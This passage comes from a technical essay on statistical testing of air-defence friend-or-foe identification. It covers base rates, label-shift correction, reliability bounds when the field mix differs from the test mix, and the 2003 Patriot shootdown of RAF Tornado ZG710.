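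Training data show the same effect. At the US Army's National Training Center, where lasers record who "kills" whom, friendly fire accounted for at least 1% of the visiting side's vehicle losses. The resident opposing force trains there all year and is very good, so visitors lose many vehicles to it, which keeps the friendly-fire share low. For artillery, 3.6% of all fire missions hit friendly forces, but only about a third of missions hit anything. Of those that did, about one in ten hit friendly forces.

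Some Army writers preferred to compare the 35 deaths of 1991 with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which gives less than 0.2%. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison suited a war between equals, in which relative losses help decide who wins. It argued that when victory is not in doubt, planners should ask what is killing their own troops, and that the share of casualties caused by friendly fire is the better guide. Neither ratio measures misidentification, because seven of the 35 died when a missile malfunctioned in flight and hit their vehicle, and nobody counted how many times troops met a friendly vehicle and correctly held their fire.

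### What a "hostile" label is worth

When US Patriot crews fired in 2003, they were firing at a real missile 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how that figure depends on the base rate. Call the base rate b, the chance that the system labels a real foe hostile s, and the false-hostile rate f. The probability that an object labelled hostile really is a foe is

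bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

Before the system classifies an object, the odds that it is a foe are the number of foes divided by the number of friends, which depends on the war. A "hostile" label multiplies those odds by s/f, which depends on the system.

The table compares a test in which half the objects are foes with a field that has 4,000 friends for each foe. In every row, the system recognises 99% of real foes.

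| False-hostile rate | Chance a "hostile" label is right, in the test | Chance it is right, in the field | Friends labelled hostile per 100 foes met in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 2.4% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 20% | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 71% | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 96% | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

If a system classifies 99% of friends and 99% of foes correctly, its "hostile" labels are almost always right in the test, but in the field about 40 friends get that label for every foe that does. The test also can't distinguish between the error rates that matter most. With 1,000 friendly tracks, a system that errs once in 10,000 has a 90% chance of making no mistakes, and one that errs once in 100,000 has a 99% chance. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of "hostile" labels in the field are correct, testers would have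 to show that the system mislabels fewer than about 1 in 77,000 friends. By the zero-failure bound explained earlier, that takes about 230,000 friendly tracks without an error.

Bayes' rule also reconciles the Army's 18% (2 of 11 engagements) with the rate per flight. Two errors in 41,000 friendly flights make f equal to 1 in 20,500. If Patriot recognised every real missile, a "hostile" label multiplied the odds that the target was a missile by 20,500. Those odds started at 9 to 41,000, so they rose to 4.5 to 1, which matches the 82% of engagements that were correct. In a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly flights, the same performance would have led to about 1 friendly engagement in 20,500. The difference between that and 2 in 11 comes entirely from the base rate.

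A low probability doesn't settle whether to fire. In 2003 commanders feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, and a 20% chance of such a missile might justify a shot that a 20% chance of a reconnaissance plane would not. The base rate also varies from minute to minute. The 4,000-to-1 ratio is an average over a month and a whole theatre of war, and a warning that the enemy has just launched a missile might change the odds on a particular track to 1 in 10. With a false-hostile rate of 1 in 1,000, a "hostile" label on that track would then be right 99% of the time instead of 20%, provided that the warning was correct and did not come from the same misread track. (People may also change how readily they call something hostile when foes are rare, a separate effect that the section on testing the crew and the machine together covers.)

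### Correcting for the new frequencies

Many classifiers learn from examples and output a probability for each class. If half the training examples were foes, those probabilities rest on the assumption that half the objects in the field will be foes too. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a way to correct this without retraining. Each class's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its share in the field to its share in the training data, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

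With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old ones. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of friends and foes assigns a 99.9% probability that a track is hostile, or odds of 999 to 1. In a field with 4,000 friends per foe, the corrected odds are 999 to 4,000, or a probability of 20%. The original output would have to be 99.99975% for the corrected probability to reach 99%.

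Few classifiers are accurate at such extremes. The correction assumes that the outputs are calibrated, meaning that of all the objects given a 99.9% chance of being hostile, 99.9% are. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) points out that modern neural networks aren't calibrated, and adds a step to adjust their outputs before the correction. But to confirm a figure like 99.99975%, testers would need hundreds of thousands of tracks that scored that high.

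The correction also needs the new class frequencies, which nobody may know during a war. One way to estimate them uses the error rates from the test. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this method approaches the right answer as the data grow, and bounded its error. It works even with a biased classifier, as long as the test contained every class and the classifier can tell the classes apart to some extent. With two classes, if the system labels a share h of field objects hostile, the estimated base rate is

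b = (h − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a system with s at 99% and f at 1 in 1,000 classifies 40,000 field tracks, of which 10 are foes. It will label about 50 tracks hostile, the 10 foes and 40 friends. The formula then gives a base rate of about 1 in 4,000, which is correct. But the number labelled hostile will vary by chance. About 5% of the time it will be 39 or lower, and the formula will give a negative number of foes. Lipton and colleagues warn that their method can produce negative weights for rare classes, and they replace these with zero, which in air defence would mean concluding that there were no foes.

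Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the probabilities instead of the final labels. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects every output, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. In one experiment they trained a neural network on 500 examples of each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 in which one class made up only 10%. Over ten runs, their method estimated that class's share at 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for the method based on error rates. Correcting the outputs with their estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true frequencies. But an estimate that is off by several percentage points would be useless where the true share is 0.025%.

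Later researchers have improved the estimates. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, showed that the method based on error rates is less efficient because it discards information by reducing probabilities to labels. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) applies the idea to data that arrive over time. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports consistently better results than the repeated-averaging method on two standard image sets. For air defence, though, flight schedules may give a better count of friendly aircraft than any of these methods, and the number of enemy attacks can only be guessed in advance.

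Lipton and colleagues recommend testing equal numbers of each class when the future mix is unknown, because such a test measures the error rate within every class. Testers make a mistake if they use the share of "hostile" labels that were correct in that test to predict the share in the field. If false-hostile errors are the main concern, the test should include far more friendly and civilian tracks than foes, since only those tracks can be falsely labeled hostile.

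### When the friends change too

All the methods above assume label shift, which means that the proportions of the classes change but the objects within each class look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues proved that the error rates within each class then also stay the same. The assumption is plausible for some diseases, whose symptoms may not change when an epidemic makes them more common. For aircraft, it requires friendly jets in the war to have the same mix of heights, routes and transponder faults as friendly jets in the test.

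This assumption fails in the imaginary war in the first section. The overall false-hostile rate there was about 1 in 10,000, almost entirely because of the 1% of friendly flights with silent transponders. In the test with 9,999 answering tracks and one silent track, the expected rate was about 1 in 500,000. An analyst who corrected perfectly for the base rate but kept the test's false-hostile rate would calculate that 99% of "hostile" labels in the field were right, when the true figure was 71%.

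A war with more silent friends and a war with more silent enemies could produce the same radar picture, and better statistics can't distinguish them without a further assumption or knowledge of what the field objects really were. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that many combinations of objects and classes fit the same observations, so the data cannot show which one is true. Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check, in which analysts reweight the test data to match the estimated field frequencies and compare the result with what the sensors recorded in the field. A large mismatch shows that label shift is a poor description. A close match is weaker evidence, because a few hundred silent jets among 40,000 flights would barely change the overall picture.

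*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) calls the assumption "often too strong" for real use, giving the example of hospitals with different equipment, and tests a version that lets each class change by a small amount. Even a small change can greatly increase the rate of a rare error. If the probability of any event within a class may change by 0.001, a false-hostile rate of one in a million could rise to about one in 1,000, and the chance that a "hostile" label is right would fall from 99.6% to about 20%.

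Another approach is to specify what may change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the class frequencies and a few features change together, but everything else must keep its old relationship to them. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the class frequencies change differently under different conditions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends the method of Saerens and colleagues to some cases in which both the classes and the features change. The 2022 method would suit the imaginary war best, because the transponder's reply could be one of the features allowed to change. An evaluator would still need a false-hostile rate for silent friendly aircraft, and couldn't estimate it from a test with one silent track in 10,000.

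## Bounds when the mix of conditions differs from the test

A few error-free trials in a rare condition limit how much that condition can add to the overall error rate, even though they can't show that the system is safe in it. Suppose an air-defence battery correctly classifies six friendly aircraft whose transponders are silent. By the zero-failure formula, its error rate for such aircraft is below 39% at 95% confidence, which is a very weak bound. But if only one friendly aircraft in 500 has a silent transponder, even a 39% error rate for those aircraft adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the rate for all friendly aircraft. The addition could be larger if silent transponders are more common than that.

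Bishop and Povyakalo showed how to combine the limits for all the classes into one bound for any mix. The usual bound of 3/N requires the test to have the same mix as the field, as in the statistical testing described in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997). Bishop and Povyakalo let the two mixes differ, but they still assume that the trials within each class are a fair sample of that class, that all trials are independent, and that none ended in an error.

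### One bound from many classes

Suppose testers sort demands into m classes and run nᵢ trials in class i. Let qᵢ be the unknown error rate in that class, and pᵢ the share of field demands that belong to it. (The first section used n for field exposure and p for error rates. The symbols here follow Bishop and Povyakalo.) The field error rate is

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Many combinations of class error rates are compatible with a clean test. The confidence region contains every combination for which the chance of a clean test is at least α:

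(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ ≥ α

In this region, one class can have a high error rate only if the others have low ones. The upper confidence bound is the largest value of Q in the region.

A computer can find that maximum, but the exact solution has up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidate points and doesn't reveal how the bound responds to a change in the mix. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each term (1 − q)ⁿ with e^(−qn), which is never smaller. This enlarges the region, so the answer can only err on the high side. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a simple sum:

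n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

At 95% confidence the right-hand side is about 3. It works like a budget. Raising the error rate of class i costs nᵢ per unit and adds pᵢ per unit to the field error rate. In the worst case, all the errors are where the budget buys the most, in the class with the highest ratio of field frequency to trials. As long as that class has at least three trials (five for 99% confidence), it uses up the budget before its error rate reaches 100%, and the bound is

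q = max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If the class has fewer trials than that, its error rate reaches 100% before the budget runs out. It then contributes its whole frequency pᵢ, and the remaining budget goes to the class with the next-highest ratio. Bishop and Povyakalo call this bin-filling, because each class is like a bin that can hold no more than pᵢ.

If the test has the same mix as the field, every ratio pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N, and the formula gives the familiar 3/N. An evaluator who instead bounded each of five classes separately and added the weighted bounds would get a figure nearly five times as high. Adding the bounds this way treats all five classes as being at their limits at once, which would make a clean test much less likely than 5%.

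### How a rare class can dominate

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 clean trials in five numbered classes. The descriptions in this table are hypothetical, as is the war, but the numbers are theirs:

| Friendly aircraft | Clean trials | Share of test | Share in the war | War share ÷ test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets in close formation, answering | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| Single jets, answering | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
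| Any aircraft with a silent transponder | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| Helicopters and transports, answering | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| Airliners, answering | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

If the war had the same mix as the test, the 95% bound on the false-hostile rate would be about 1 in 1,000. In the war shown, silent aircraft are ten percentage points more common, and the exact bound rises about 40-fold, to 1 in 25. The approximate formula gives a 51-fold rise, to 1 in 20. The two differ because the test included only six trials of silent aircraft, too few for the exponential approximation to be accurate. The approximation allows an error rate of up to 50% among silent aircraft, compared with 39% in the exact calculation.

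The bound rises, though the system has not changed, because six trials with silent aircraft can't rule out that it is terrible with them. It may in fact be excellent with them. Bishop and Povyakalo also express the loss as a number of relevant trials. Dividing 3,000 by 51 gives 59, so for this war the 3,000 trials give no better bound than 59 trials with the right mix, including all six silent aircraft.

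The rarer a condition is in the test, the more an error in its estimated frequency matters. If planners expect a condition once in a million demands and test it in that proportion, but it occurs once in 10,000, the bound may rise a hundredfold.

### Padding the rare classes

Testers can fix this by running more trials in a class than its expected frequency calls for. To protect the bound against a rise of Δp in a class's frequency, they need N × Δp extra trials in that class, which here is 3,000 × 0.1 = 300. With 306 clean trials on silent aircraft, the bound for the war in the table returns to 1 in 1,000.

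Adding trials to one class protects the bound only if that class becomes more common. If jets in close formation became ten percentage points more common instead, the bound would be about 1 in 440. Adding 300 trials to every class makes the test 1,500 trials (50%) larger, and keeps the bound at 1 in 1,000 even if several classes become up to ten percentage points more common at once.

Testers could also avoid predicting the mix by choosing a "fair" test profile, one that makes the bound insensitive to later changes in use. Bishop (2002) looked for such a profile in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, scaling the bound by how often a program runs each piece of its code. In his example, a program has two branches of equal length. If testers use both equally, a later shift from one branch to the other doesn't raise the bound. But if they spend 99% of the test on one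 branch and users then divide their time evenly, the bound rises 17-fold. He doubted that testers could achieve a perfectly fair profile for real programs, whose loops and subroutines tie the branches together. A fair profile is easier to achieve with classes of aircraft, because testers can choose how many of each to fly or simulate.

The next table applies the approximate formula to four test plans, including an even split of the original 3,000 trials. All bounds are at 95% confidence and assume no errors.

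| Test plan | Total trials | Expected mix | Silent aircraft up ten points | Any one class up ten points | Any mix at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 300 more silent aircraft | 3,300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 78 |
| 300 more in every class | 4,500 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Even split, 600 per class | 3,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 200 |

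The even split needs no extra trials and its bound is never worse than 1 in 200, but it weakens the bound for the expected mix by a factor of 2.5. Adding trials of silent aircraft seems best if testers are fairly sure which class might grow, partly because a pilot can switch a transponder off. The extra trials also make the test more likely to find a real fault. If the system misidentifies 1% of silent aircraft, going from six trials to 306 raises the chance of detecting the problem from 6% to 95%.

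For systems with many rare classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a less demanding precaution, running at least five trials in each class. For 50 rare classes, that adds at most 250 trials to the 4,600 needed to show an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. But five trials preserve the bound only while the class makes up less than 5/4,600 of field demands, or about 1 in 900, and would be almost no help if the class grew to 10%.

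### Comparing the two mixes as a whole

The bound so far depends on sorting demands into classes, which takes judgement. Other bounds don't need classes. Suppose that any given condition, however finely described, is at most M times as likely in the field as in the test. The field error rate is then at most M times the test error rate. Each rate is the sum, over all conditions, of the condition's frequency times the chance of an error in that condition. The chances of error are the same in both sums, and each frequency is at most M times as large in the field, so the field total is at most M times the test total. If the test error rate is 1 in a million and M is 100, the field error rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

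The approximate bound rose 51-fold in the five-class example because the largest ratio is 51. Testers who know only that number and keep the original mix would need about 153,000 clean trials to get the bound back to 1 in 1,000. If they had a list showing which class the ratio came from, they would need only 300 more silent aircraft.

Statisticians often measure the difference between two mixes with a single distance instead. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two mixes. The field error rate is at most the tested rate plus this distance. If the tested rate is 1 in a million and the total variation is 0.01, the field rate could be as high as just over 1 in 100.

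Chi-square distance adds up the squared differences in frequency, each divided by the condition's frequency in the test. If the tested rate is r and the distance is χ², the field rate is at most

r + √(r(1 − r)χ²)

When r is 1 in a million and the chi-square distance is 1, this bound is about 1 in 1,000. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives all of these bounds from the single principle that reducing each situation to "error" or "no error" can't make two mixes easier to tell apart.

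The imaginary war in the first section shows how loose the bounds can be. There, 1% of friendly flights had silent transponders, but in the 10,000-track test only one track in 10,000 did. The expected error rate in the test was about 1 in 500,000. These are the bounds an evaluator would get by starting from that rate:

| Measure of the difference | Its value here | Bound on the field error rate |
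|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 1 in 100 |
| Chi-square | 0.98 | 1 in 710 |
| Largest ratio, M | 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| True field error rate | | 1 in 9,900 |

A total variation of about 0.01 means that about 1% of flights are of a different kind. That share is 5,000 times the tested error rate. The bound has to allow for the system getting every one of those flights wrong, because total variation doesn't measure how well the system handles them. To guarantee that an error rate of 1 in a million no more than doubles, an evaluator would need a total variation, or a chi-square distance, of no more than about 1 in a million.

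Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* when bounding how much a small change in a model's parameters could alter the probability of a rare event. A standard variance-based bound on the relative change grows as one over the square root of that probability, which is a factor of 1,000 for a 1-in-a-million event, although the true relative change is usually modest. They call this bound "rather useless" and recommend Rényi divergence, which averages a chosen power of the ratio between the two mixes. A higher power gives more weight to the conditions whose frequency grew most. In the imaginary war, a bound based on the tenth power is about 1 in 3,400, between the chi-square bound and the one from the largest ratio.

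The bound based on the largest ratio, M, is the tightest in the table, but it is fragile. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which the test covers n equally likely conditions and the field adds one more. With 10,000 conditions, the two mixes are nearly identical, but M is infinite because the extra condition never occurs in the test. Liu and colleagues quote a bound that allows for such exceptions. If M is instead a chosen limit, the field error rate is at most M times the tested rate, plus the share of field demands whose ratio exceeds M. If the ratio is at most 10 for all but 0.1% of flights, a tested rate of 1 in a million gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the exceptions.

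An evaluator also has to justify the value of M or the distance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the total variation bound to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. It warns that a small sample from the field isn't enough to determine the distance without assumptions about the kinds of documents in it. The same holds for aircraft, since a sample of 300 wartime tracks would probably include no example of a condition that affects one flight in 1,000.

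### Conditions that no test contained

If a class had no trials, nᵢ is zero, so errors in it use none of the budget and the class adds its whole field frequency to the bound. Suppose the testers in the five-class example had left out the six silent aircraft. If silent aircraft made up 0.2% of flights, the bound would be 0.2% for them plus 0.1% for everything else, or about 1 in 330. More trials in the other classes could not bring it below 1 in 500. If silent aircraft made up 10.2% of flights, the bound would be more than 1 in 10.

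A class that nobody listed isn't in the formula at all. The frequencies of the listed classes add up to 100%, so the calculation leaves no room for anything else, and the result looks just as precise as it would if the list were complete. An evaluator should add a term for the share of field demands that fit no class on the list. (Investigations of real shootdowns, covered in the next section, found combinations of conditions that testers had not included.)

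That share can be estimated if there are records from the field. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of observations that belong to a kind seen exactly once. If eight of 1,000 logged flights each had a kind of track that appeared only once, the estimate would be that about 0.8% of future flights will have kinds of track not yet in the log.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives a related upper bound on the chance that the next session with an AI system will show a kind of failure that no earlier session did. Testers can check the bound after every session and still trust it when they stop. The method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that this chance is below some limit, such as 10%. In the simplest version, the money grows by 10% after each session with no new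 kind of failure and shrinks by 90% after each session with one. If the chance of a new kind of failure were above 10%, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. When the money reaches that amount, testers can therefore stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure is at most 10%.

If nothing new turned up, the gambler would reach 20 dollars after 32 sessions. Real systems fail in more varied ways. Li and colleagues sorted records of AI coding agents into 538 kinds of failure and needed an average of 3,045 sessions to get the bound below 10%. For a limit of 1 in a million, the simplest version would need about 3 million sessions with nothing new, the same number the rule of three gives.

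An air-defence evaluator could use the same method to count new conditions instead of new failures. But Li and colleagues require the sessions to come from the field's mix of conditions, or from a mix whose ratio to it is known and limited. The evaluator can therefore use peacetime flights to estimate how incomplete a list of conditions is for peacetime, but not how many kinds of track will appear only once an enemy starts jamming.

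### Modelling the operating conditions

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a way to write down the field's mix of conditions explicitly for systems such as obstacle detectors on trains. Engineers list the things a train may meet and their properties, such as the type of signal, its distance and the weather, and divide each property into a few ranges. Each combination of ranges is a class. The engineers then give the frequency of each property separately and describe how some properties depend on others (skiers, for example, are unlikely in hot, dry places). An algorithm uses this information to calculate the probability of each class.

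Wiesbrock shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of classes, using a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the system's accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting each result by its class's frequency in the field divided by its frequency in the test. Importance sampling, in which testers deliberately oversample dangerous conditions, uses the same correction.

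Reweighting changes the estimate only if the test produced an error, because zero errors remain zero whatever the weights. If one of the six silent aircraft in the five-class example had been misidentified, the raw error rate would be 1 in 3,000, but the reweighted estimate for the war would be 10.2% × 1/6, or 1 in 59. That estimate depends on a single aircraft, and Wiesbrock notes that reweighting also requires recalculating statistical significance. The method needs test data from every class found in the field.

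This creates a conflict over how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock wants engineers to keep dividing until every case within a class is equally likely to fail, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. Ten properties with four ranges each give more than a million combinations, so a test of 3,000 aircraft would leave almost all of them empty. If engineers use a few broad classes instead, every class has data, but a dangerous condition may be hidden inside one of them.

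Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how much performance can vary within a broad class. They tested software that finds people in images from car cameras. It found 65% of about 24,650 people overall and the same share on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method estimates the rate for each situation separately, with its own uncertainty, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. The combined estimate was also 65%, but by their measure it was about 21 times more uncertain than an estimate from the pooled data.

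If fog at dawn or dusk grew from 0.1% to 10% of cases, the overall share of people found would fall only from 65% to about 61%, because errors are common in all conditions. If nearly all errors came from one rare class, as in the imaginary war, the same change could multiply the error rate by almost 100.

Sorting results into the wrong condition can also distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues moved a few of the clear-day results into the foggy group, the software's apparent performance in fog visibly improved because there were so few real observations. In the five-class example, suppose two of the six "silent" aircraft had actually been answering. With only four relevant trials left, the limit on the error rate for silent aircraft would rise from 39% to 53%.

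Reweighting, like the label-shift methods in the previous section, assumes that each class keeps the same error rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails, using systems that may decline to answer when unsure. In one experiment, requests that the system was not built to handle rose to 30% of the total, and the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75%. Exact reweighting restored this share to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests. When the error rate changed while the requests looked the same, there was no visible change in the mix for reweighting to correct. Recalibrating with fresh labelled data helped after a small change, but the system lost about half its answers. After a larger change, the recalibrated system declined to answer anything. A battery would face this problem if an enemy's new jammer made familiar-looking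 tracks harder to classify.

An average also doesn't protect the people in a small class. Wiesbrock describes a train system that meets its overall target for detecting people on the track while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned ones, and argues that each group needs its own limit. The same argument applies to airliners. If they made up 1% of the traffic near a battery, the battery could misidentify one airliner in ten and still meet a bound of 1 in 1,000 for all friendly and civilian aircraft.

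### Who could supply the frequencies for a war

All of these calculations need more than a list of possible conditions, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) stresses. It cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The model's average would be 87% if nine in ten questions came from the easier set, and 59% if nine in ten came from the harder set. The underlying study, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), chose its mixes for illustration and did not measure how people use the model.

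Frequencies are easiest to get for products already in use. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, estimate each class's frequency as a range. If mᵢ of M logged demands belong to a class, the range runs from mᵢ/(M + s) to (mᵢ + s)/(M + s), where the assessor chooses s to represent doubt about the log. With s = 2, a log of 1,000 flights with two silent transponders gives a range of 0.2% to 0.4%. An evaluator could put the upper end into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. But the range only reflects the small size of the log, so it would not cover a war in which 10% of aircraft were silent. Tunctürk and colleagues had no log for their case study, which tested language models that extract chemical hazard warnings, so they declared a mix of 20% simple cases and 80% complex.

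*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a manufacturer of self-driving cars could track how often its cars meet each class of situation. When the cars enter a new city, the whole fleet reports the situations it meets. The manufacturer uses these reports to update the frequencies, recalculates the risk and runs more tests where they reduce the risk most. For a class with tᵢ tests and no failures, the model estimates a failure rate of 1/(2 + tᵢ). The best allocation then gives each class a number of tests roughly proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a class that is 100 times rarer gets about a tenth as many tests.

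A war offers no such learning period. The batteries are armed from the first night, and the flights that would reveal the new mix are the flights at risk, so the initial frequencies have to come from planners. Wiesbrock would have the customer, which for an air-defence system is the armed forces, state them in the requirements. In the US, they could go in the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile, a document that sets out how the military expects to use a system. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, testing should stress a system to at least the limits of that profile. This helps to prevent empty classes, but it doesn't establish how often each condition will occur.

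Planners know some of the frequencies better than others. Besides flight schedules, they have maintenance records, which can show how often transponders fail in peacetime. The frequency of a combination, such as a silent transponder on a jet descending towards a battery under attack, is harder to estimate. The enemy can also change the mix on purpose. If jamming makes friendly transponders seem silent, how often this happens depends on where and when the enemy jams.

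For such classes, a maximum frequency is easier to defend than an estimate. Bishop and Povyakalo give the number of clean trials needed in a class that could make up as much as p_max of the field, for a target error rate q:

n = (p_max / q) × ln(1/α)

If planners allow for up to 30% of friendly aircraft appearing silent, a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires about 900 trials with silent aircraft. A target of 1 in 100,000 requires about 90,000, more than twice the 41,000 coalition flights of the Iraq war.

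## When several faults occur together: the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and Flight PS752

A combination of faults brought down the British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003. Its transponder was silent, possibly for the whole mission, but the aircraft came under fire only when it descended towards its base, within reach of a Patriot crew that was working alone and expecting missiles. To estimate how often such accidents will happen, an evaluator needs to know how often the faults coincide, which can be far more often than if they occurred independently.

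### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the pilot had just begun his descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile struck. He and his navigator died instantly.

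The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no reply. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but this covers more than the decision, so the two figures need not conflict.

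The board listed eight contributory factors. The first was Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which included the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

ZG710's transponder passed a ground crew test of its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. It considered a power failure the most likely explanation, and learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedures for lost IFF only if they knew it had failed. The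 board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

Coalition aircraft had a second, unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would have made no difference that night.

The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so knowing that the two were flying as a pair would have given the crew a strong clue that ZG710 was friendly.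 The board suspected that the battery's isolation had also made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms. The board called the crew "fully trained", but Flight International (2004) described them as newly trained. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The remaining factors were the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route. The board thought the rules were too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. ZG710 followed the published heights and speeds, but the planners who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

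The transponder was the only equipment the board believed had broken. The software applied its criteria, the Patriot crew followed their rules, and the Tornado flew the approach it was supposed to fly.

### What the military could have known beforehand

The US military already had evidence about the transponders. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4's very poor performance in the war was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. An evaluator in 2002 could have used those exercises to estimate how often friendly aircraft would appear silent, at least under exercise conditions.

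UPI (2003) describes another warning, an August 1993 test of Patriot and other air defences in airspace dense with friendly aircraft. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in 1996 that the test had led to "unacceptably high levels of (simulated) fratricide".

Some of the other factors could have been found without a test. An inventory would have shown that the communications suite was missing, and a map would have shown that the route back to Ali Al Salem passed within reach of the batteries. The Defense Science Board described a general tendency to assume that air-defence systems routinely shared data, when the links were inadequate and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

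The power failure that the cockpit did not display was less obvious, and emerged only during the inquiry. But testers could have found out how a Patriot battery would respond to an aircraft with a failed transponder without knowing what might cause the failure.

Neither investigation mentions a test that combined these factors, with a silent jet descending to land near an isolated battery whose crew expected missiles. Such a test could have been small. Five factors could each be present or absent: a silent transponder, a descent towards the battery, missing Mode 1 codes, no outside picture and a recent missile warning. They make 32 combinations, so running each one five times takes 160 trials. If one combination leads to an error half the time, the chance of seeing at least one error in its five trials is 97%. An error would show that the combination is dangerous, though not how often it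 occurs in a war.

According to Flight International, the Ministry of Defence spoke of "unique circumstances". Almost any accident is unique when described by eight factors, so we can infer little from that about how soon a similar one will follow. Patriot missiles hit another friendly jet less than two weeks after this accident.

### The Navy jet and the F-16

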